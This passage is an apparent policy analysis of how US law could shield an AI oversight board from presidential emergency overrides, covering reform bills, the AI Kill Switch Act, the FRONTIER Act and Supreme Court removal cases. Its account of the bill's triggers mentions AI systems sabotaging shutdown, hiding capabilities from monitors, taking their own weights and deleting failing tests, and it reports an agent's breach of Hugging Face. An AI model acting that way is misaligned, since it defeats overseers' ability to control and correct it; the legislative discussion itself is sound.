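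There is a case for having no fast track. A Senate bill usually needs 60 votes to end debate, so 41 senators can block it. The reform bills remove this obstacle so that a minority can't end the declaration of a genuine emergency by stalling. But Congress can already reverse a board's decision by passing an ordinary law, and a fast track would make that easier by reducing the number of senators needed from 60 to 51. Drafters who want a strong board might therefore offer the fast track only for orders that stop or restrict a model, and leave orders to start a training run the board has refused to the ordinary process.

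Even the ten days are a problem if the president orders a training run to start. When an emergency ends under the ARTICLE ONE Act, officials must stop using the powers, return unspent money and terminate contracts made under them. These duties don't undo a model's training, and nobody can recall model weights once a company has published them. The AI statute should require the company to stop the run when an override expires, secure the weights and keep the model out of use until the board approves it. Congress should have to approve irreversible actions, such as publishing the weights, in advance.

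The bar on repeat declarations needs different wording as well. AI changes so quickly that a president could point to a new Chinese model every few months and say that circumstances had changed. The AI statute could instead forbid a second override of the same decision, or of another decision that refuses substantially the same run. It should also limit the total number of days, because under the reform bills the bar takes effect only when the first period runs out. A president could arguably declare the emergency again the day before and gain almost another full period.

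Congress should also have to vote on the override separately. After a serious cyberattack, members might approve a long list of emergency measures without noticing that one of them sets aside a decision of the board. The ARTICLE ONE Act lets them strike a law from the list, but they couldn't approve that law's general use while forbidding its use against the board. A separate resolution that names the board's decision would avoid both problems.

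Requiring congressional approval would protect the board only from overrides that lack a majority in Congress. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, expected Congress to approve most emergencies under Paul's 2024 bill. Supporters can reply that Congress created the board and should be able to overrule it. That reply will be less satisfying to someone who wants the board to hold out against a frightened majority in the first days of a crisis.

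### What a notification duty needs

Congress can't vote on an override it doesn't know about, such as one made through an unpublished is-informed letter. A board could learn from the news that the government had taken an approved model offline. The statute therefore needs a notification duty, and the NEA is an example of how one can fail. Goitein found that the executive branch appears to have stopped sending the required spending reports more than twenty years ago, except for emergencies that rest only on IEEPA. Presidents kept their emergency powers anyway because those powers did not depend on the reports.

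Under the NEA, nobody may use an emergency power "unless and until" the president specifies the law that grants it, and the reform bills keep this rule. The oversight statute should likewise make notice a condition of any override: "No action that alters, suspends or defeats a decision of the Board has legal effect until the President delivers written notice of it to Congress and the Board."

Under the ARTICLE ONE Act, the new reports go to the speaker and minority leader of the House, the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee and the Senate Homeland Security Committee. An AI statute should also require notice of an override to the Senate's leaders and the committees on commerce, armed services and intelligence. The board needs the notice most, because it can tell at once whether an order conflicts with one of its decisions. Some notices will contain secrets, so the board's members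 will need security clearances. The REPUBLIC Act's section on presidential emergency action documents, which are orders and plans that officials prepare before a crisis, is a useful model. That section requires the government to give clearances to the leaders of the relevant committees and some of their staff.

In June 2026 Anthropic cut off access to its models within hours of receiving the letter, so notice a week later would be of little use. For an order to start a refused training run, the statute could require at least 72 hours' notice, since a large run takes preparation. An order to stop a model may be more urgent, for example if someone is stealing its weights. In that case the president could send a short notice at the same time as the order and a full one within a day.

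Congress could also ask to see some orders before a crisis begins. The REPUBLIC Act would give it presidential emergency action documents within three days of their approval, and H.R. 3908 would do so within 30 days. Either bill could show Congress an order already drafted to override the board, if the order met the bill's definition of such a document.

The reform bills require the notice to describe the circumstances, the expected duration, the planned actions and the laws that authorize them. If the president overrides an AI board, the notice should also identify the decision, the company and the model, cite the exact provision of law, and explain why the president could not wait for the board to reconsider.

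An order issued without notice should have no legal effect, and the board's decision should remain enforceable. The official should attach a copy of the notice to the order, with any secrets removed, so that the company can tell whether notice was given. The statute should also withhold the protection of section 707 of the Defense Production Act from a company that obeys an order without that copy, because the company might otherwise still find it safer to obey.

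### A sunset on the override and a sunset on the board

A sunset on an override protects the board, because the board's decision takes effect again unless Congress extends the override. But if the board itself has a sunset, a president who dislikes it can wait for it to expire and veto any bill to renew it. Presidents have had the same advantage over emergencies since *Chadha*, because they can veto a resolution to end one.

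Congress often puts expiry dates on new programs, as it did with the Pentagon's AI steering committee. It also lets laws lapse even when many of its members want to keep them. The Defense Production Act lapsed in 2025, as did section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2026, which the administration wanted restored. Congress would be less likely to renew a board that the president wanted to eliminate.

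A president may also fill the gap left by an expired law. When the export control law lapsed in 1983, President Reagan declared an emergency and continued the controls under IEEPA. Goitein notes that Congress had expected presidents to use IEEPA in this way. If the AI statute expired, a president could use IEEPA to control foreign dealings in AI without a board. Because such an emergency would rest on IEEPA alone, all three reform bills would exempt it from a vote.

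There are reasonable arguments for an expiry date. A definition of advanced AI that Congress writes in 2027 may make little sense by 2034, and some members will vote for a regulator only if it is temporary. Congress could address the first concern by keeping the board in place, letting only the technical definitions expire, and providing a fast-track vote on new definitions.

If the sponsors need an expiry date to win votes, they should make it more than ten years away. The Constitution prevents anyone from serving as president for longer than that, so no single president could wait the board out. The sponsors could also keep the ban on unapproved training runs in force after the board expires. Developers could not then start new runs until Congress renewed the board or changed the law, which would give both developers and the president a reason to support renewal.

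## The view that the law should contain its own limited emergency power

Some AI emergencies could do their damage before Congress has time to vote. Supporters of a built-in emergency power expect that if the board's statute gives officials no quick way to act in such a case, they will act anyway, using a power from another law with whatever limits that law has. These supporters therefore want the drafter to write a narrow emergency power into the statute and forbid officials to use any other.

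### The case against borrowed powers

The main example is the June 2026 order that took Anthropic's newest models offline. The office of Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, complained in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law". Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes that AI is subject to state laws and general-purpose statutes because lawmakers haven't agreed on a federal framework.

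Congress did not write those statutes with AI models in mind, so their procedures fit AI badly. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. A power written for AI could require written reasons, an expiry date and a prompt hearing. Rozenshtein thought the export order legally plausible but concluded that Congress would have to set standards and a defined process if the government wanted to switch models on and off.

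Anthropic's statement supported a government power to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said that the order did not meet this standard. Amodei, the company's head, had proposed much the same thing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* days before the letter arrived, and so before the loss of its two best products gave the company an obvious reason to ask for more process. He compared the regulation he wanted to the Federal Aviation Administration's control of aircraft, and would limit the power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

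Writing a detailed procedure for AI emergencies into the statute would also give judges more reason to conclude that an older, more general law does not supply a second one. Relying on this too heavily would be risky, though, because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act contained an emergency procedure and the Bush administration bypassed it.

### What counts as an incident under the AI Kill Switch Act

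Lieu and Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) as H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill is in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair in November, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends.

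The bill applies to AI systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It covers companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue test might leave out a system in its first year on sale, because it would have no earnings from the previous year. The secretary of homeland security must update both definitions by rule every year, and could close that gap or open others.

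The secretary can issue an emergency order only after a "covered incident", which means one of four things happening outside a structured test:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
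- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

Only the second of these requires a minimum harm. The fourth is very broad. The bill gives serious examples, such as a system that obtains its own weights without permission, but they are only examples. A coding agent that deletes a failing test so that its work looks finished has arguably pursued an unintended goal. A secretary who wanted to stop a model that an oversight board had approved could probably find an incident to cite.

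The definition is also too narrow in places. Lieu's office says the bill addresses both the Hugging Face breach and the dispute over Anthropic's models, but neither fits easily. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties, while the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The sponsors could answer that the agent had left the test by the time it reached Hugging Face, but the bill still would not cover an unreleased model. In Anthropic's case, the concern was that people could get around Fable's safeguards. If nobody had yet caused serious harm that way, the secretary would have to argue that a model obeying a malicious user had escaped its developer's control.

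These gaps matter because the argument for a built-in power assumes that officials will use it instead of borrowing one from another law. If the definition of an emergency leaves out the cases that worry them most, they will go back to export law.

### How an order would work

Once an incident has happened, the bill's procedure runs as follows:

1. The secretary, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, determines that a covered incident has occurred. The secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but doesn't need their agreement.
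2. The secretary may order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. This can include cutting off particular users, cutting off everyone, or shutting the system down.
3. The company must preserve the model's weights and operating data, tell affected users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has obeyed. The department then checks by audit, inspection or other means.
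4. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force in the meantime.
5. The secretary has five days to decide. If the secretary does not answer, the bill treats the petition as denied.
6. The company can ask the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review the order, if it files within 60 days of the order.

The secretary must also send Congress a report that identifies the company, the actions ordered and the determination behind them.

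A company that disobeys an order faces a penalty of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a chance for a hearing. The limit for violating the bill's other duties is $2 million a day. At $20 million a day, a company with the minimum $500 million in revenue from a covered system would lose all of it in 25 days, so few companies would ignore an order while they challenged it.

The petition offers little help because the same official who issued the order decides whether to reconsider it, and can reject the petition by doing nothing. The bill doesn't require written reasons at either stage, so the company could reach the D.C. Circuit without any explanation of why its petition failed. The bill doesn't set a timetable for the court or a standard for how closely the judges must examine the order. It gives only the company a right of review. In June 2026 one of Anthropic's customers sued over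 the export order, but this bill mentions neither customers nor a board whose approval an order has set aside.

### What the bill leaves out

The report to Congress has no deadline, so the secretary could send it months after the order. The order has no expiry date either, and the bill doesn't require the secretary to lift it when the danger has passed. It could therefore remain in force until the secretary withdrew it or a court struck it down.

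No independent body takes part in the decision. The president can remove the secretary and both officials the secretary consults. This is reasonable for a standalone bill, since no oversight board exists. But if Congress copied the text into a board's statute, the president's cabinet could reverse any approval the board granted.

The bill also doesn't address the powers that officials now borrow from other laws, so it would add an emergency power without removing any. The day after it became law, the Commerce Department could send another export letter on the same grounds as before.

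The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), introduced the same day by Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts), fills several of these gaps. Section 8 would let the commerce secretary restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of incident.

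| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Activities an order can stop | Operation of systems that a company offers to others | Development, deployment and internal use |
| Expiry | None | 45 days at most for a provisional order; 90 days for a final order, renewable any number of times |
| Notice to Congress | A report with no deadline | A copy of the order within three days |
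| Challenge inside the department | Petition; silence means denial | Hearing and decision within 30 days of a request; the secretary must justify the order |
| Court review | D.C. Circuit | Federal district court in Washington, but only after a final order, except for constitutional claims |
| Other powers | Not mentioned | Excluded if the official acts on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk |

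The last row shows the closest that any of these bills comes to replacing powers borrowed from other laws with a built-in one. Section 8 would be the "exclusive means" by which any official, "including the President", could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could authorize such a restriction only if it expressly referred to Section 8. An order issued in any other way would be unenforceable, and a developer could challenge it in court.

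The clause covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, so an official could not avoid it by calling the restriction a side effect. But it applies only if the official acts, at least in substantial part, because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could avoid it by giving a different reason. For example, the Commerce Department relied partly on a rule about exports to foreign military-intelligence services in June 2026, and it could say that its concern was espionage. A drafter could prevent this by making the clause depend on what the order does to the model, with a short list of exceptions for matters such as ordinary criminal investigations.

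The clause also bars the use of other powers only for actions that limit a model, so it would not block a Defense Production Act order to train one. In a board's statute, the ban on other powers should be wider than the emergency power, so that it covers orders to start as well as stop.

Another weakness of Section 8 is that courts could not review a provisional order, except on constitutional claims, until the secretary issued a final one. A secretary could keep a model offline under a provisional order for longer than the June restrictions on Anthropic lasted, let the order lapse, and never have to defend the evidence before a judge.

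### Section 108 of the Atomic Energy Act

Congress wrote a much older emergency power into nuclear licensing law in 1954. Section 108 of the Atomic Energy Act, reproduced in the U.S. Code as *Suspension of licenses during war or national emergency*, applies "whenever the Congress declares that a state of war or national emergency exists". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which now grants nuclear licenses, may then suspend any of them if it judges this necessary to the common defense and security.

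A presidential declaration alone can't activate the power. The regulator still decides on each license, even in wartime. An AI statute on this model would leave the board in charge during an emergency and give it extra powers, whereas both 2026 bills give those powers to a cabinet secretary.

During the declared emergency, section 108 also gives the commission less reassuring powers: it may order a licensed facility to operate, take back nuclear material, and send people into a plant to run it. The commission can therefore compel activity as well as stop it, although it can only order the operation of a facility that already has a license. The government must pay just compensation for any damage. An equivalent AI provision would let the board order a company to run a model the board had approved, but not to train one it had refused.

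Congress hasn't declared war since it passed section 108, and the power seems never to have been used. That record is little evidence of how well the power would work, but it suggests that a trigger controlled by Congress keeps the use of an emergency power rare. The nuclear commission can manage with such a demanding trigger because its ordinary powers let it order an unsafe reactor to shut down. An AI board would need the same ordinary power over models, or officials facing a dangerous one would have to wait for Congress or rely on another law.

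### A power to stop but not to authorize

A drafter can let officials act faster than they could under section 108 by limiting what they may do. The clause might read: "An order under this section may suspend, slow or restrict the training, release or use of an AI system. It may not authorize or require any activity for which this Act requires the Board's approval, unless the Board has given that approval."

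The two kinds of order warrant different treatment because officials can usually correct a mistaken stop by lifting it. The company loses money and its customers lose a service, which may be serious if a hospital or a cybersecurity team depends on it. But nobody can undo the theft of a model that should never have existed, or recall its weights once they are public. Hastings-Woodhouse's rules for halting and restarting training have the same asymmetry.

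The wording needs care because an order to stop one thing can require a company to do another. The AI Kill Switch Act asks the secretary to consider measures such as moving users to "an earlier version" of a system. That is sensible if the earlier version is safe, but the board may have withdrawn its approval of it. The bill also leaves the list of possible orders open-ended by saying that they "may include" the named actions, whereas an AI statute should list every order the secretary can give.

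Control of the model's weights is another possible loophole. An official who shuts a model down has good reason to make the company preserve its weights, both as evidence and in case the shutdown turns out to be a mistake. If the order also let the government take a copy, the Pentagon could run the model on its own computers while the company's version stayed offline. The clause should allow the government to inspect and secure the weights but forbid it from moving or using them without the board's consent.

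Even with these limits, an official with a stop power can override the board's approvals, though not its refusals. The statute could require the official to notify the board at once and let the order lapse after seven days unless the board confirmed it. The board would decide whether the evidence justified a longer stop, and could allow the company to keep working on a repair in the meantime.

### When the government says it must deploy

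A power that only lets officials stop models would not help in an emergency in which they want more AI. For example, a foreign government's AI agents might be breaking into power companies, and the Pentagon might say that only a model the board has refused can find and repair the weaknesses in time. If the argument for a built-in power is right, officials would then borrow the power they need from another law, probably the Defense Production Act.

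Supporters of the stop-only rule can reduce the number of such cases without giving up the rule. The statute could require a few board members to be on call and decide emergency requests within 24 hours. They could approve a model for named users, for one purpose, and for only a few days. The board could also examine models for defensive use before any attack, so that officials would already have an approved model to use.

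An approved model will often be good enough. Anthropic said in June that models defenders use every day can find flaws like those the jailbreak had exposed. But those flaws were minor, and an attack by a more advanced system might require a more advanced defense. If approved models were in short supply, Congress could borrow from section 108 and let the board order companies to provide them, with compensation.

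The board may consider the request and still refuse. In that case, a stop-only statute deliberately leaves the president no recourse except to persuade Congress. A drafter who finds that unacceptable would have to add a power to authorize, and the president could then use the emergency power to override the board's refusals.

### The objection that the power becomes routine

Critics of built-in powers worry that officials will use them far more often than the drafters expect. Export law was an awkward tool, which gave Anthropic's defenders something to attack. A secretary with clear authority would face less resistance. The routine renewal of national emergencies supports this worry.

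The FRONTIER Act could follow the same pattern. It requires a new finding, based on current facts, before each 90-day renewal, but the same secretary makes every finding and the bill sets no limit on renewals. A cap on the total length of an order would prevent this. If the danger lasted longer, the board could withdraw its approval through its normal procedure.

A loose trigger would also make the power routine. Anthropic argued that a government recall of every model with a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt all new deployments, because no company can yet prevent such jailbreaks. The company has an interest in saying so, but the point also applies to the AI Kill Switch Act's wording. Unintended behavior is common in current models, so a power that depends on it would almost always be available. The trigger should require a written finding of severe harm that is under way or about to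 happen.

Officials could also use the power without issuing an order, by asking a company to withdraw a model, as David Sacks says the administration first did with Fable. If the company agrees because it fears an order, there is no order to report to Congress or challenge in court. The statute could close this gap by requiring officials to notify the board within a day of asking a developer to withdraw an approved model.

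Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would discourage routine use in another way. An agency would generally have to sue to restrict a model. If a catastrophe was imminent, it could act first, but the restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. Under both 2026 bills, the company has to bring the case instead. The framework would also let the agency act only on specified violations, such as an independent evaluation that finds a significant risk of catastrophe, and not on its own view of the danger. That would make political misuse harder, but the agency might be unable to act on a threat the evaluators had missed. Officials would then have the same reason to borrow a power as they had in June.

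## The view that no wording will bind a determined president

Exclusion clauses, supremacy clauses, votes in Congress and built-in emergency powers all depend on a president obeying a clear statute, or a court stepping in if not. Skeptics doubt that either will happen, for two reasons. Some hold that the Constitution gives certain executive and military powers to the president alone, so no act of Congress can limit them. Others think the legal question hardly matters, because politics rather than law restrains presidents in an emergency.

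### The steel seizure of 1952

The leading case on the constitutional argument began as a labor dispute. In April 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike. President Truman believed a strike would endanger the troops, since nearly all weapons contain steel. A few hours before it was due to start, he ordered the commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. He reported this to Congress the next morning and again twelve days later, but Congress took no action.

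Two statutes let the president take property under certain conditions. One was the Defense Production Act (DPA), which still included a power to seize property. The government admitted it had not met these conditions, and called the DPA's procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. It relied instead on the president's constitutional powers as chief executive and commander in chief.

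The government lost *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) in the Supreme Court by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. He also noted that in 1947, while writing a law on labor disputes, Congress had rejected an amendment that would have let the government seize plants in an emergency. He rejected the military argument, writing that keeping labor disputes from stopping production was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities".

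Truman gave the mills back, and the workers went on strike for 53 days. The case closely matches the conflict a drafter has most reason to fear, in which a president orders a private company to produce something the president considers vital to national defense.

### What a shield changes

Black's rule was stricter than most of his colleagues wanted. Only he and Justice William O. Douglas insisted on specific constitutional or statutory authority for a seizure, according to the encyclopedia entry *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer 343 U.S. 579 (1952)*. Later courts have relied more on the separate opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions into three categories:

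1. The president acts with Congress's express or implied authorization. Presidential power is then at its greatest, and anyone who challenges the action has a heavy burden.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the outcome is likely to depend more on events than on legal theory.
3. The president acts against the express or implied will of Congress. Presidential power is then "at its lowest ebb", because the president has only his own constitutional powers, minus any that Congress has over the same subject.

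In the third category, a court can uphold the president only by finding that Congress had no power to act on the matter. Jackson put the steel seizure there because Congress had set three policies on taking property and Truman had followed none of them.

A shield for an AI board is meant to put the president in the third category. Without one, a president who ordered a company to start a training run could cite the DPA and claim the first category. If a judge ruled that the DPA didn't cover AI training, the president could still claim the second. A statute that forbids the run without the board's approval, and bars using the DPA to avoid that requirement, closes off both arguments. The president could then argue only that Congress may not restrict the president at all, a much harder case to win. That difficulty helps explain why the Justice Department, defending warrantless wiretapping in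 2006, argued first that Congress had authorized it.

### Powers that Congress cannot limit

Presidents sometimes win in the third category. In 2002 Congress passed a law letting Americans born in Jerusalem have "Israel" recorded as their birthplace in their passports. Two administrations refused to comply, because the United States took no position on who owned the city. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court held that only the president can recognize foreign governments and their territory, and that Congress could not make him contradict himself in a passport. Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting, objected that the Court had never accepted a president's direct defiance of a statute in foreign affairs.

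Presidents have done worse when they claimed a general power to deal with a crisis. Besides the steel case, they lost *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), on military commissions, and *Little v. Barreme* (1804). In *Little*, Congress had authorized the navy to seize American ships sailing to French ports during a conflict with France, but the president's orders also covered ships sailing from them. A captain who followed those orders had to pay damages to the owners of the ship he seized.

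In these cases the president won where the Constitution assigned him a specific task, and lost where Congress had its own powers over the subject. Congress has a good deal of power over military supply. Jackson pointed out that Congress alone raises the money for the armed forces and may decide how they spend it on procurement. Congress also makes rules for the forces, which he thought might limit even the president's command of them "to some unknown extent".

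The board should therefore have a fairly strong legal position when it refuses a training run, whether the developer is a private company or a Pentagon contractor. That position would be weaker if it tried to control how a commander used an approved model in battle. Jackson himself would have given presidents the "widest latitude" when they commanded force against the outside world. A prudent drafter would give the board authority over building and releasing models, and leave most decisions about using approved ones in combat to the military.

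Two other presidential powers could undermine the board without overriding any of its decisions. The president controls classified information, and courts are reluctant to interfere with that control, so they might not help a board member who could not get a security clearance. The president can also pardon federal crimes. The Sanders and Casar bill would send violators to prison, but a president could pardon a company's executives once they had started the run. A pardon can't cover future crimes, state crimes, or damages owed to private parties. A drafter should therefore not rely on criminal penalties alone.

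### The argument that only politics restrains presidents

The practical form of the view does not depend on presidents winning any of these constitutional arguments. Its best-known defenders, the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, argue in *The Executive Unbound* (2011) that a strong presidency is inevitable in the modern world. Harvard Law School's *New book by Vermeule and Posner* quotes Vermeule describing Congress and the courts as "marginal actors" who complain from the sidelines but mostly end up deferring to the executive.

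The book argues against what it calls "liberal legalism", which Healy's review explains as the belief that laws made by legislatures and guarded by judges do and should constrain the executive. But its authors don't expect a dictatorship. They think political and social pressures have restrained presidents better than the statutes written for that purpose. Samples concludes in *After The Rule Of Law* that the president in their account is "not really unbound".

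The history of the laws discussed so far gives this view plenty of support. The executive stopped sending most of the spending reports that the National Emergencies Act requires, and lost no powers as a result. The 2024 act on TikTok may be the best example, because President Trump set it aside just by telling the Justice Department not to enforce it, without using any emergency power.

Some evidence points the other way. Truman obeyed the Court in wartime, and in 2020 the Commerce Department obeyed a single trial judge who blocked the first TikTok ban. *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)* (Huq 2012), a review of Posner and Vermeule's book, opens with a White House meeting during the financial crisis of September 2008. The administration needed Congress to authorize money for a rescue, and the House voted down the first bill four days later. Posner and Vermeule can fairly reply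 that Congress gave in within a week, but the administration still waited for a vote while facing a possible collapse of the banking system.

These examples show how hard it is to separate law from politics. Truman was deeply unpopular in 1952, so politics may have forced him to return the mills, but the ruling gave his opponents a clear charge against him. Similarly, South Korean legislators who opposed martial law in December 2024 had a constitutional rule that let them vote to end it. Mortenson points out in *Law matters, even to the executive* that many constitutional and international rules depend on what most people would call voluntary compliance. Nobody can physically force a president to obey an AI statute either. That makes the statute less reliable than a law against theft, but it may still affect what officials are willing to do.

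Posner and Vermeule argue that vague standards in administrative law leave the executive unbound, because courts can relax their scrutiny. The Claremont Review of Books' *A review of The Executive Unbound* replies that the same vagueness has strengthened the courts, which can also tighten their scrutiny. Either reading is a reason to write precise rules for an oversight board. If the law requires "appropriate consultation" with the board, a frightened judge can accept a telephone call. If it requires four votes of approval, the judge will find it harder to rule that a company with no votes has complied.

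### *Trump v. Slaughter*

A president may not need to defy the statute. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and antitrust law, from dismissal. Its five members serve seven-year terms, and the FTC's statute let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025, President Trump dismissed the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these, telling them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

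Roberts, writing for the majority, reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one person, who must be able to remove the subordinates who exercise it. He put the removal power beyond Congress's control, along with the powers to pardon, to veto bills and to recognize foreign governments. The Court overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the 1935 case that had upheld the same FTC provision. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, noted that *Humphrey's* was the only example Jackson had given of a president at the "lowest ebb" of power.

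The Court found that the FTC exercised executive power by making binding rules, deciding cases against companies, and suing in federal court. An AI board would probably do at least the first two. More generally, the majority treated an agency as executive when it carries out Congress's instructions against private parties. Refusing a company permission to train a model seems to fit that description well. If the government ran the AI project itself, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, the president's case might be stronger, because the board would be giving orders to other executive officials.

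The majority did not decide whether Congress may protect the Federal Reserve or the judges of specialized courts such as the Tax Court. It also said Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, if they exercise no executive power.

The ruling directly concerned only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar bodies at will. Sotomayor named nuclear energy first among the fields that Congress and past presidents had kept at a distance from party politics. This complicates Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, which uses the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as its model of a board with binding powers.

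### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the Court decided *Trump v. Cook* (2026) by five votes to four. President Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, in August 2025 over alleged mortgage fraud unrelated to her official work. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". The Court let Cook stay in office while her case continued because the president had not given her proper notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. He may try again if he follows that procedure.

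The majority also held that the protection itself was constitutional. It relied on the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress set up in 1791 and 1816 with much the same independence from the president. Roberts wrote that the founders knew even a suspicion of political control could damage a currency.

Arguing that political control of advanced AI would be at least as dangerous probably wouldn't satisfy the Court, even if it is true. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) calls the Federal Reserve the only exception so far, and suggests that the Court may look for founding-era precedents in future cases. It is hard to think of one for AI. Congress also couldn't safely put the AI board inside the Federal Reserve, because the majority declined to suggest that Congress could give the bank new regulatory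 powers "attenuated from monetary policy".

### How a president could empty or refill the board

The president could therefore probably dismiss the board's members without declaring an emergency or giving a reason. Restricting dismissal in the statute is still worth trying, since the Court has not ruled on every kind of body, but the drafter should assume the restriction will fail.

If the law requires the board to approve each new training run, an empty board blocks them all, so a president who wants to speed up AI development would rather refill the board than leave it empty. The new members could reverse a refusal by an ordinary vote, and none of the statute's protections against override would apply. The president would have used no power that an exclusion clause covers, and Congress would have no override to approve, because the board would have changed its own decision.

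The president may not even have to dismiss anyone. The Court in *Humphrey's* observed that someone who holds office at another's pleasure can't be expected to remain independent of that person's will. Members who had watched the FTC dismissals might approve a run to keep their jobs.

The wording of the voting rule can slow a president who removes board members to get a run approved. Suppose a five-member board votes three to two against a run, and the president dismisses the three. If the statute requires approval by four fifths of the members in office, the remaining two can approve the run unanimously. If it requires four votes, they can't approve it until at least two new members join. The statute should therefore set both the required votes and the quorum as fixed numbers. Boards do shrink this far, as the FTC had only two members when the Court ruled.

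New board members would normally need the Senate's consent. The general law on acting officials does not cover members of boards that govern independent agencies, so the drafter should have the board govern an independent agency and expressly forbid acting members. The president could still make temporary appointments during a long Senate recess. If the president's party controls the Senate, confirmation may delay a new majority by only a few months.

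### A ban that does not need a quorum

One reply is to put the prohibition in the statute itself, so that it applies even when the board cannot meet, for instance because the president has dismissed its members: "No person may begin a covered training run without the recorded approval of at least four members of the Board. A vacancy, the absence of a quorum or the passage of time is not approval."

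The constitutional risk is fairly low, because Congress can regulate commercial activity directly. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies, and lists quorum and supermajority requirements among the options left to Congress. A company that could not get a decision for months might argue that the government had denied it due process. Congress could reduce that risk by letting the company ask Congress for approval instead.

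If a court strikes down the limits on dismissal, the rest of the statute may stay in force. The majority in *Slaughter* noted that in earlier cases the Court had removed only the invalid limit and left the agency's powers in place. Justice Neil Gorsuch warned in a separate opinion that the president would now control wide powers that Congress had given to agencies it believed were independent. To take those powers back, Congress would probably need enough votes to override a veto. A president could thus use an AI board with the power to license every advanced model to reward friendly companies and punish others.

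Congress can plan for this. A 1985 budget law gave a role in spending cuts to the comptroller general, who heads Congress's audit office. The law included a fallback in which Congress would vote on the cuts itself if a court rejected that role. The Supreme Court rejected it in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), and the fallback took effect. The AI statute could provide that if a court invalidates the limits on dismissal, or if the president dismisses a member without cause, the board's approvals take effect only after Congress passes a joint resolution. A president could then refill the board but would gain little. The dismissal clause is riskier than the court-ruling clause because a judge might see it as penalizing the president for using a constitutional power.

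### Moving decisions to a court or to Congress

Federal judges with life tenure would be much harder to pressure. Such judges sit on the court that approves foreign-intelligence wiretaps, and Congress could create a similar court to approve AI training runs. But the Constitution allows these judges to decide only legal cases. Deciding whether a model is safe enough to build requires technical forecasts and a choice about how much risk to accept, which looks more like a regulator's job. In 1930 the Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal about a radio license because the lower court had acted as an administrator, deciding for itself what the public interest required.

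A narrower role for judges would be safer. The board would decide first, and its approval would take effect only if a judge, after hearing both sides, found that the evidence met a standard set in the statute. To ensure that someone argues against the approval, Congress could let states or competing developers join the case if the run would harm them. New members appointed to approve a dangerous run would then have to defend their reasoning in court.

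Congress could instead create a specialized court like the Tax Court, with technically trained judges. Its constitutional position would be less certain, because *Slaughter* left open whether Congress may protect such judges from removal. Sotomayor questioned how they could be exempt from the majority's reasoning, which treats deciding cases inside an agency as an executive task. A president who lost before such a court would have a good reason to test that protection by removing a judge.

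Congress may also keep some of the work. An office in the legislative branch could test models, question developers and publish its findings. It couldn't issue licenses, because *Bowsher* held that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. But the office could recommend a run, and the statute could require an act of Congress before the run began. This requirement would be constitutionally strong but very slow, and legislators would have to vote on technical questions they had created a board to avoid.

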